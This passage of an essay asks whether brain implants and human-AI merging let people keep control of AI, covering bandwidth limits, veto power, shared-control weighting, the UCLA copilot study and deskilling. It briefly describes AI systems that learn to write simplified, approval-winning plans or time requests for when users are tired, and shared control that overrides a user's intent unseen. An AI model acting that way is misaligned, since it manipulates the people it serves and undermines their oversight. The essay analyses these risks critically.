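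The assistant mostly fails the last condition, because many of its answers are new and Otto can't have accepted them before. If his notebook said 53rd Street on Monday and 54th Street on Tuesday, in handwriting that wasn't his, we would say that someone had tampered with it. Biological memories also change without our permission, but no company decides how. If the assistant is part of Otto's mind, an update he didn't ask for alters his mind. Clark and Chalmers noted that, on their view, interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

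None of the conditions requires Otto to be the only user, and a married couple can share an address book. It helps to separate the assistant's record of Otto's life from the general model that interprets it. The record could meet all four conditions if he can read it and nobody else changes it. The model is more like a well-informed adviser with many other clients.

So the extended mind is a partial answer to Schneider. A person could plausibly gain an artificial part and remain a person, but that doesn't settle which changes she could survive. Turner and Schneider point out that on the psychological-continuity view, a device like Otto's could help preserve someone whose memory is failing. But they also discuss narrative views, on which being the same person requires a story that connects one's life. Cameras and social media already arrange people's pictures into stories for them. If an AI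 did all the arranging, Otto might no longer be the author of his life story. Losing an artificial part can also harm a person. One woman who had to give up a brain implant described it as losing herself.

### One AI model, many people

An AI model that serves many connected people raises the question of how many minds there are. Shiller's concept of enbrainment, from *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026), is useful here, though he applies it to AI systems on their own, not to people linked to them. A mind is "enbrained" to the extent that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its thinking, keep the same roles over time, and work only for that mind. Human minds largely fit this description. Ruth's visual cortex, for example, has processed visual information for her all her life and never for anyone else.

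AI in a data centre doesn't fit. The same chips serve one customer after another, and different machines may produce the beginning and end of an answer. Shiller compares this with a website that uses radio noise to generate random numbers. Its receivers always do the same job, but for lotteries, scientists and game designers, so they belong to none of these users.

Some philosophers think a person lasts only as long as the physical basis of her basic mental abilities, or of her capacity for consciousness. If they are right, a system whose hardware changes from moment to moment may not be one lasting individual. Shiller allows that the right response may instead be to reject those theories, or to accept that something can persist as software.

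Suppose a thousand people, including Ruth and Otto, have links to one model. If a mind needs dedicated parts, they are a thousand separate human minds using a common service, and none has merged with anything. If the right pattern is enough, there may be a thousand mixed minds, each made up of a brain and whichever run of the model is serving it. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, which fits this second count. For all thousand brains to belong to a single mind, the common part would have to form aims of its own and coordinate the brains in pursuing them. Shared information isn't enough, or the readers of a newspaper would be one mind.

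Some consequences follow whichever count is right. If three doctors each independently misread one scan in ten, all three will misread the same scan one time in a thousand. If they all rely on a model that misreads one scan in twenty, and never overrule it, they will all be wrong fifty times as often. An update to a shared model could also shift a thousand people's judgement in the same direction overnight. Musk's balance of power between people with AI extensions works much less well if they share the same extension.

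### Three brains and a falling block

Linking people to each other avoids the problem of an AI partner with alien aims, and researchers have tried a very simple version. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see a falling block and the gap it had to fill. The third, the "receiver", could see the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to turn it.

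Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds. The flicker produces a matching rhythm in the brain, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. A computer passed the answer to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. The coil gave a pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light for "turn", and a weaker pulse that produced no flash for "don't turn". The receiver then chose by looking at flickering lights too. The senders saw the result and had one chance to send a correction.

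Five groups each played 16 rounds and got an average of 13 right (81%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team also had the computer corrupt some of one sender's answers, and the receivers learned to give more weight to the other sender.

Sending information from two brains into a third without surgery or speech is a real achievement, but very little information got through. Each sender gave at most two yes-or-no answers a round, so no more than four bits reached the receiver's brain in that round. If turning the block was right half the time, a final choice that was 81% accurate reflected only about 0.3 bits of information about the right move. The receiver didn't see the gap through the senders' eyes or learn why they had answered as they did. Everyone had agreed beforehand that the flash meant "turn", and a lamp on the table could have carried the same message.

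### Coalescing minds and hiveminds

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe what a much richer link might do. They start from operations that treat epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments afterwards, one half responds to things the other seems not to know about. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse, in which enough artificial connections between two brains would turn two minds into one. An exocortex could connect the brains. Weaker links might only improve communication or let people copy memories from each other, and over time the borders between people might come to seem unnecessary.

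The two halves of a brain develop together, though, and nobody knows whether two adult brains, each with its own way of encoding the world, could learn to work as one. The closest natural case suggests that brains can share a lot without becoming a single mind. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, sisters whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue. Their family believes that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes, yet their preferences differ. When Krista ate ketchup, which Tatiana dislikes, Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue.

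John Danaher and Steve Petersen think complete union might be good. In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), they accept that most people find the idea frightening, but argue that hiveminds are plausible enough to take seriously. They argue that values change, so people who prize individuality today shouldn't assume it will always matter so much. They also argue that a hivemind could be desirable in itself and allow its members, or whatever they had become, to flourish.

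The argument from changing values is a good reason not to dismiss hiveminds out of disgust, but a weak reason to join one. If we are unsure what will turn out to matter, we should be wary of a step that may be impossible to undo. Many of the benefits also seem to require closeness rather than union. Two brothers who quarrel about caring for their father might stop if each could feel how tired the other was, but they would have to remain two people to forgive each other.

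### Consent, dissent and responsibility

Consent to a hivemind is unusual because the person who gives it may not be there to withdraw it. A patient who agrees to an operation can complain afterwards. If Ruth joins a hivemind and it later reports that it is glad she did, that is the hivemind's opinion and not necessarily Ruth's. Danaher and Petersen could reply that every major decision works a bit like this, since parents, for example, become people who can't imagine life without their children. But a father who regrets having children can still tell his friends so. A trial link that ended automatically after a week would help, because each member could then decide alone whether to return. Even then, Ruth would still have other people's memories, and perhaps some of their wishes, when she made that decision.

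Dissent is a harder problem for the merged group itself. Groups correct their mistakes partly because someone disagrees, goes away and collects evidence. A hivemind could contain disagreement, as one person's mind does when she can't decide whether to change jobs. But a member whose view lost every time couldn't leave, hire a lawyer or publish her argument, and the rest might experience her objection as a passing mood.

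In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues discuss responsibility and argue that the main philosophical accounts of group action don't describe linked minds well, because they usually begin with separate people who have their own intentions and then combine them, as a committee or an orchestra does. They want a framework with several dimensions, since the technologies may link people in very different ways and to different degrees.

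If three surgeons linked their brains for an operation and one of them cut an artery, the hospital would want to know who had decided to. With a link as simple as BrainNet, it could check the computer's log to see who sent which answer and whether the machine had altered it. With a much richer link, the intention might have formed across all three brains. Erler and Müller note that even one person's implant might act on an automatic thought that she barely controlled. In linked surgeons, one surgeon's automatic thought could move another's hand. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of an AI might share responsibility, as a person today answers for what she did last year. That may be fair for copies that would all have acted alike, but it is hardly fair to a surgeon who had doubts about the cut if the link gave her no way to refuse it.

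## Does a faster connection keep the human in control?

Musk's case for merging assumes that people lose control of AI because they exchange information with it too slowly. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his latest forecast, from 30 October 2026, that output from Neuralink's implant will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Faster output would keep people in control only if they had much more to express than they can say or type, and if expressing it faster gave them more say over what the AI does.

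### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. To estimate this rate, they worked out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. When typing, for example, hitting a key harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

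A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An English word has about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess. So the typist's rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists who have to copy random letters slow down sharply, which suggests that they normally rely on this predictability.

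Slow fingers might explain the typist's result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The contestant studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible positions, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-breaking contestant did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He then needed about seven seconds to turn the cube. If his hands had been the main obstacle, studying the cube should have taken him far less time than turning it.

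Much more information enters through the senses, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, more than a hundred million times the typist's output.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister list about 5 for memorising strings of ones and zeros, 39 for speech across 17 languages, and up to 50 for recognising objects. But a home internet connection is millions of times faster than any of these.

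### What speech implants transmit today

On 28 October 2026, Neuralink reported that one participant in VOICE, its speech study, had reached 75 words a minute in his first week with the implant. The system used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of words wrong. With the same assumptions as for the typist, five characters per word and one bit per character, this is:

75 ÷ 60 × 5 × 1 = 6.25 bits per second.

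Counting only the correct words lowers the rate to about 5.9 bits per second, and the true figure is a little lower because a listener can't tell which words are wrong. People don't pick words at random, so treating all 125,000 words as equally likely would give a rate that is far too high, at about 17 bits per word and 21 bits per second.

Neuralink says the speed is comparable to normal conversation, but *«Телепатия»* (2026) points out that the company gave no direct comparison. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) adds that Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper on the result and has not said what task the participant was doing or whether his performance lasted.

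Other implants give some idea of typical speeds. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* reports on a man with ALS who talked at about 32 words a minute, at his own pace, for more than 248 hours in total. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute on an imagined keyboard.

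| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second before errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined keyboard | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Speech implant in self-paced conversation (2024) | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's VOICE participant (2026) | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Very good typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | – | 13.3 |

The implants in the 2023 and 2026 rows used vocabularies of the same size. The 2026 implant was about a fifth faster and its error rate was three quarters lower, though one person in each study is too few to establish a trend. The improvement is very welcome for someone who can't speak, but anyone who can would be more than twice as fast talking to the computer.

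Words per minute may also become a misleading measure. If a man thinks "decline politely" and an AI system writes a 400-word letter in a few seconds, the pair has written very quickly, but he has contributed only two words. Musk's forecast could therefore come true in words per minute without anyone making decisions faster.

### Is there more in the mind than people express?

Matt Angle of Paradromics replies to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Paradromics develops implants with high data rates, so it has a commercial interest in bandwidth. Angle is willing to accept that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits per second, and he calculates that a telephone modem from 1959, at 100 bits per second, could transmit everything a person decides to do.

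His argument for faster implants is about experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also has to aim, balance and feel the ball leave his hands. Describing the posture of just 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes about 465 bits per second. A paralysed man could play by telling a robot "left" or "right", but he would miss most of the fun.

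This is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to move or see again, but it has little to do with supervising AI. Angle's concession about decisions is more relevant, especially since he would benefit from arguing the opposite.

He also explains why an implant may have to record far more data than it passes on. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, but it sends only a few characters to the billing office. Similarly, more electrodes can make a decoder more accurate even if the user decides no faster.

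Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times (2024), objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Counting these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he finds the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and approving or rejecting an AI's plan is a conscious task.

A harder objection is that all these measurements come from behaviour. An architect might picture a whole house in a minute and need an hour to describe it. If a decoder could read the picture directly, she would save most of that hour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of plans and meanings may exist, and says that its size "remains an empirical question". Zheng and Meister think the impression of such a stream is largely an illusion, because someone who could think any one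 of a thousand thoughts in the next second may feel as though she is thinking all of them. They predict, though nobody has tested it, that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

Even if the inner stream is rich, the architect would have to decide which parts of it she means. Jiang notes that the brain prepares words that a person never says and actions that she cancels. The architect's mental picture might include a balcony she has already rejected and a staircase left over from another project. If the decoder extracts 500 details, she has to check them through a series of conscious decisions. Letting the AI guess which details she meant would be quicker but would leave more of the design to the AI.

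A fast link might be more useful for transferring what people already know. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If engineers ever learned to read such memories, an AI system could quickly learn a lot about a person's tastes and past choices. This would help it guess what she wanted, but she would still need time to form an opinion about a plan she had never seen.

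### Eyes and ears already supply plenty

The link would also have to carry information from the AI to the person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people have little need for a new way to get information into the brain. The retina already sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at finding meaning in them. Sending more data would do little to speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also got faster. Those parts include almost the whole brain, so speeding them up would amount to building a human-level AI. Bostrom saw no reason to implant such an AI when it would work just as well outside the body.

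Reading speeds support him. Zheng and Meister list reading English at 28 to 45 bits per second, a tiny fraction of what the eye could deliver. An AI system can already fill a screen much faster than anyone can read it.

Supporters can answer that an implant might deliver information in a more useful form than text. Angle suggests that some brain areas hold compact, high-level representations, so stimulating them could produce a rich experience with relatively little data. This avoids Bostrom's point about the amount of input but, like the exocortex, depends on knowing which brain activity carries which meaning. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, adds that the new knowledge would have to fit with the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills.

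Bostrom recognised that his argument is weaker for people whose senses are damaged. It also doesn't count against implants that read from the brain, and people send information to computers much more slowly than they receive it.

### How much time a perfect link would save

Suppose an engineer has an hour to decide whether to approve an AI system's plan for repairing a bridge. She spends five minutes typing questions and reading the answers, and 55 minutes thinking about whether the repair would hold. A perfect link to the AI that cut the five minutes to zero would let her finish in 55 minutes, so she would work about 9% faster.

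In general, the largest possible speed-up is:

total time ÷ time not spent on transfer.

Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only one part of it improves. If the link makes transfer ten times faster instead of instant, the engineer needs 55.5 minutes and gains about 8%. Making transfer a thousand times faster adds less than one more percentage point.

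The gain from a faster connection depends heavily on how much of the task is transfer. It may make little difference to the engineer, though a perfect link would double her speed if transfer took up half of her hour. A man who writes with his eyes may spend nearly all his time on transfer, so the same technology can transform his life. At 22 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes him about 14 minutes, and at 75 it takes four.

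The five minutes are an assumption, and real work doesn't divide so neatly. The engineer may be thinking while she types, so removing the typing would save less than five minutes. Much of what looks like reading is also the work of understanding, which a faster link can't do for her. But a fast link might change how she works. If asking questions took no effort, she might ask fifty instead of five and find a fault she would have missed. The 9% therefore limits how much faster she could do the same work, but her work might still improve. A supporter could test this without surgery by giving some engineers a much quicker screen-based tool and seeing whether they find more faults.

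### A fixed gain against growing AI output

The calculation so far holds AI output constant. If that output keeps doubling, it will eventually overtake any fixed improvement in the person's speed. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that it hardly matters that a person can control ten computers at once with her mind if an AI can control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

Suppose, generously, that a link makes the engineer ten times as fast at reviewing plans, rather than 9% faster. Before she gets it, the AI produces one plan a day and she can review one a day. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling roughly every four months. Task length is different from output, and the trend may not last, so the following figures use that doubling time for the AI's output only as an illustration.

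| Time since she got the link | Plans per day | Share she could review without the link | Share she can review with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 8 | 13% | 100% |
| 2 years | 64 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 3 years | 512 | 0.2% | 2% |

A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, so she would fall behind after roughly 13 months. A hundredfold gain would last 27 months. The more realistic gain of 9% would last about two weeks.

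If AI progress were slower and output doubled once a year, the tenfold gain would last more than three years. A delay can be valuable if people use it to write rules or improve safety tests. The engineer's own thinking time limits how much each upgrade to the link can add, though supporters might hope to keep upgrading it.

The illustration assumes she has to review every plan herself. She could instead check a random sample, or have a second AI system look for the plans most likely to be dangerous. Either would let her keep some control over a much larger output, and neither needs a brain implant. But she would then rely on the sample being large enough or on the second system being honest.

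### What people add to capable AI

Staying involved is more attractive if people improve the AI's work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The researchers expressed the 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

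People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to work alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments, and a faster link wouldn't improve their judgement.

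These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the experiments came before today's models and in most of them people chose from a fixed set of options. In the few tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although the difference could have been due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where a partnership might help most.

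Later trials used chatbots. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases to manage. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference material, but no better than GPT-4 by itself.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested about 1,300 people on medical scenarios. When given the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group without them. Communication was a large part of the problem. Users often left out details because they didn't know they were important, and they often failed to recognise the right answer when the chatbot gave it. Sending the same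 words instantly would have fixed neither problem. A link that read everything users knew about their symptoms might have helped with the missing details, but so might a chatbot that asked better questions.

Both trials used models that their makers have since replaced, and neither tested people with brain implants. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person improves a capable AI's work simply by being closely connected to it.

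### A slow person can still hold a veto

None of these experiments measured who was in charge. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision, even where the AI was better at the task. For the fake hotel reviews, this lowered accuracy by four percentage points. A website's owners might accept that loss so that a person decides whose review to delete, but a hospital reading scans might not.

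The bridge engineer doesn't have to match the AI's speed to control what happens to the bridge. If the construction firm can't begin work without her signature, the bridge will stay as it is until she approves a plan, even if the AI produces 512 a day. She can refuse a plan with only one bit of information. She most needs enough time, a plan she can understand, and a rule that nothing happens while she is thinking.

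She can't use her veto on everything. If the AI system also makes 10,000 small choices a day, such as which bolts to order, she would have to leave most of them to it and focus on the few that are expensive or hard to undo. This is how the head of a large organisation keeps authority over people who together know and do far more than she does. This approach works less well when waiting is dangerous. When a power line fails, a grid operator can't spend an hour considering the response, so people have to set the automatic system's limits beforehand.

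A veto also costs money, and rivals who do without one will finish sooner. Supporters of merging are right that this puts pressure on firms to drop the veto, but making the reviewer 9% faster would do little to relieve it. Laws requiring every firm to get a human's signature would do more. But a signature offers little protection if the engineer has relied on the AI for so long that she can no longer spot a bad plan.

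Speed does matter when someone has to stop an action already under way. If a robotic arm is swinging towards a woman's face, half a second could decide whether it hits her, so she needs a connection with a short delay rather than high bandwidth. An emergency button works well for most people, but a man who can neither press one nor speak may have no way to stop a machine except through his implant. If the decoder missed "stop" as often as Neuralink's gets words wrong, it would fail him about one time in 17, so a more reliable link would give him more control.

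## Can a connected person still recognise, make and check decisions?

A veto protects people only if its holder can still judge when to use it, and a close link to an AI system might weaken that judgement. Nadia, for example, is paralysed and uses an implant to move a robotic arm and write messages, and an AI system helps her with both. One evening she messages her brother to turn down his dinner invitation.

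She recognises the decision as her own if she can tell that refusing was her idea, not the software's. She makes it without undue influence if she would have refused no matter which draft appeared first. She can check the AI's part if she would notice if it put the wrong date in the message.

A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Nadia might feel certain that refusing was her idea when a well-placed draft had led her to refuse, or she might know that the AI wrote the message and still not notice that the date is wrong. The influence doesn't have to be deliberate, as it was with the misaligned planner on the farm, because helpful software also influences people when it puts the most likely answer first.

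### How shared control mixes two signals

In shared control, the system has to combine the user's decoded signal with a movement towards the goal that the AI has guessed. The simplest way is a weighted average, which it recalculates many times a second:

action = *a* × user signal + (1 − *a*) × AI suggestion

The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the user's brain activity has no effect on the movement, to 1, where the AI contributes nothing.

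Imagine the arm's gripper is halfway between a glass of water on the left and a cup of coffee on the right. Nadia wants the water. The AI has learned that she usually drinks coffee at this hour, so it suggests moving right at 10 centimetres per second. Her decoded signal is a command to move left, at 10 centimetres per second when the decoder picks it up clearly and at 5 when she is tired.

| Weight *a* | Movement with a clear signal | Movement with a weak signal |
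|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 cm/s towards the water | 2 cm/s towards the water |
| 0.6 | 2 cm/s towards the water | 1 cm/s towards the coffee |
| 0.5 | None | 2.5 cm/s towards the coffee |
| 0.3 | 4 cm/s towards the coffee | 5.5 cm/s towards the coffee |

When *a* is 0.3, the arm smoothly picks up the coffee and brings it to her lips. The movement looks skilful, and a nurse watching wouldn't know that Nadia was trying to move it the other way the whole time. When *a* is 0.5 and her signal is clear, the arm doesn't move. She gets nothing to drink, but at least it is obvious that something is wrong.

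With *a* set to 0.6, she gets her way in the morning, but the AI overrules her when she is tired. If *u* is the strength of her signal and *s* the strength of the AI's suggestion, she gets her way only when *a* is greater than *s* ÷ (*u* + *s*). When she is tired and her signal is weak, *a* must be greater than 0.67.

A low weight can still be the better choice overall. If the decoder gets her direction right 60% of the time and the AI gets her goal right 95% of the time, relying on the AI will bring her the right drink more often. But in the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong, her objection counts for very little.

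Many systems share control in less intrusive ways. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, engineers have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. A wheelchair that stops before it hits a wall will rarely go against its user's wishes, but software that works out what she wants to drink will do so more often.

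### The UCLA copilot experiments

In September 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a test of AI "copilots" by engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), one of the four participants was a man paralysed from the waist down, and the other three had no impairments. They wore EEG caps, which record brain activity from the scalp, and did one kind of task with a cursor and another with a robotic arm.

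In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot multiplied the paralysed man's hit rate by 3.9 and the other participants' by 2.1, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a 2024 preprint by Lee, Lee and colleagues, reports slightly higher gains. The copilot inferred the target from the cursor's position and the decoded signal, without access to the experimenters' choice, and then added its own push. The user's velocity had a weight of 0.6 and the copilot's a weight of 0.3. Unlike the weights in the simple formula, these don't add up to 1, but the principle is the same.

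The weights alone don't show how much the AI contributed, because the strength of its push varied. The team modelled the push on electrical attraction, so a target pulled harder on the cursor when the copilot rated it more likely. But the user's decoded speed was capped at 5.84 centimetres per second, so trying harder would not always have helped them overrule the copilot.

The copilot helped mostly at the end of each movement. Participants did not reach the target significantly sooner with it, but the median time they then needed to settle the cursor there fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. Participants steered the cursor to the target much as before, and the software did nearly all of the final positioning.

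For the robotic arm, the team had the AI take over from the participant instead of averaging their inputs. The participant steered the arm above a table, and whenever the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the AI picked the block up. It put blocks down on marked crosses in the same way. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports that the paralysed man moved one block to one cross in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. One of the other participants succeeded in 25 of 32 attempts with the copilot and 10 of 32 without it.

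A harder version required moving four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and moved 93% of the blocks to the right place. In some of his early trials, the software used a different rule for choosing what to pick up or where to put it down. Once it made the arm pick up the wrong block, and twice the arm reached the right cross but failed to release the block. Participants could correct a wrong choice by putting the block back.

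The experimenters always told participants which target or block to aim for, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone changes her mind halfway or wants something that isn't among the AI's options. In the cursor task, the copilot chose among nine possible goals (the eight targets and the centre), and one of them was always correct. Lee and colleagues say that for a task with no fixed goals, such as drawing freely, the system would go back to control without a copilot.

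The reported results measure speed, accuracy and how direct the path was. They don't show whether participants felt the movements were their own, noticed the copilot's pushes or could have resisted a wrong one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

The study also had only four participants, and the team had dropped two other paralysed volunteers after a day because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well. Scalp signals are weak, so an AI could help a lot. Someone with a good implant might need less help and could keep more weight on her own signal.

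### When people claim actions they did not cause

Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action. People can usually tell whether they caused their own hand movements, because they feel them in their muscles and joints as well as see the result. A paralysed person using a brain-computer interface (BCI) often has only the result to judge by.

Lynn, Berger and colleagues (2010), in *Mind control?*, asked participants to move a line on a screen with a fake brain-computer interface. A computer program controlled the line. When the line moved often, participants reported more intentions to move it than when it moved rarely. They wrongly believed they had caused the movements, and they also seem to have inferred from the movements what they had intended.

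In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) used a working BCI and sometimes made the feedback on the screen differ from what the decoder had read. This normally weakened people's sense of agency, as it does with hand movements. But when the altered feedback corrected a badly controlled movement, their sense of agency could be strong, and could even grow as the correction got larger.

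A copilot makes this kind of correction all the time. If it puts the cursor where the user wanted it, she will probably feel that she did it herself, which is harmless. But that feeling depends heavily on whether the result looks right and only partly on who produced it. If Nadia had no strong preference and the arm brought her coffee, she might sincerely say she had wanted coffee.

Both experiments involved simple movements on a screen, and neither shows that people would adopt an important decision as their own, such as refusing treatment, because a device had acted on it. They do show that a user's report of feeling in control is poor evidence that she was in control. Users also have no direct way to observe or verify how BCI software interprets their brain signals, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

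### Living with an implant

People live with implants for years, far longer than the minutes a laboratory task lasts. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people with epilepsy who had received an experimental implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. Some said the warnings gave them a stronger sense of self and more control over their lives. Others described severe distress, a loss of control and a break in their sense of who they were.

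The implant only recorded brain activity and gave advice, so people can feel estranged even when a device does not stimulate the brain. One person might use a forecast of what her brain is about to do to decide whether to go swimming, while another might start checking the device before leaving the house and stop trusting her own sense of how she feels.

Stimulators can have similar effects. For *"I Miss Being Me"* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in the brain to control their symptoms. Some felt like strangers to themselves after the operation.

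These studies can't show how common such experiences are, because the samples are small and people with strong feelings may be more willing to talk about them. The causes are also hard to separate. Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and personality, doctors often reduce a patient's drugs after surgery, and someone who suddenly needs less care has to work out a new relationship with her family. None of the devices contained a general-purpose AI. Still, the interviews are a reason to ask users of future systems about more than their typing speed, and to keep asking after the first few months.

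### Reliance and the loss of skill

Noticing an AI's mistakes takes attention and knowledge of the task, and using AI may weaken both. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper collects other people's research and contains no new experiment.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. AI agents add to this problem by producing plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and by requesting permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

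Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, training agents on those approvals could teach them to write confident, simplified plans, which are even harder to check properly.

The clearest evidence of skill loss in experienced professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier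 workload might explain some of the fall.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers were asked to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant did not make them significantly faster either. The experiment measured learning over a single session, so it shows that people can fail to gain a skill, but not that they lose skills they already have.

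In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave studied reliance more directly by giving people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlling whether an AI assistant gave good or bad advice. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 15 when the advice was wrong. The drop shows that many participants were not checking the answers, although most people would accept that trade-off if the assistant were usually right.

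Other evidence is weaker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, cite a study of 670 people that linked daily use of language models to less independent thinking. But the link may exist because people who dislike working things out for themselves use these models more.

A common reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. Pilots stay competent with highly automated aircraft partly because airlines make them practise, and doctors could practise too.

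Nearly all of this research is about AI that people use through screens, so applying it to implants is an inference. Reliance may be worse with an implant, because asking for help would take less effort and an answer that arrived as brain activity might be hard to tell from the user's own idea. On the other hand, a man who can't move his arms has no unaided skill at picking up cups to lose by using a robotic arm. He could still lose his skill at controlling the BCI itself. If a copilot always does the parking, he may get little practice at it and be unable to do it when the copilot fails.

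An implant might also detect when its user is tired. A well-designed system could then postpone important questions until she was rested, but one trained to win approval could learn to ask them while she was tired.

### Can people check a system that they think with?

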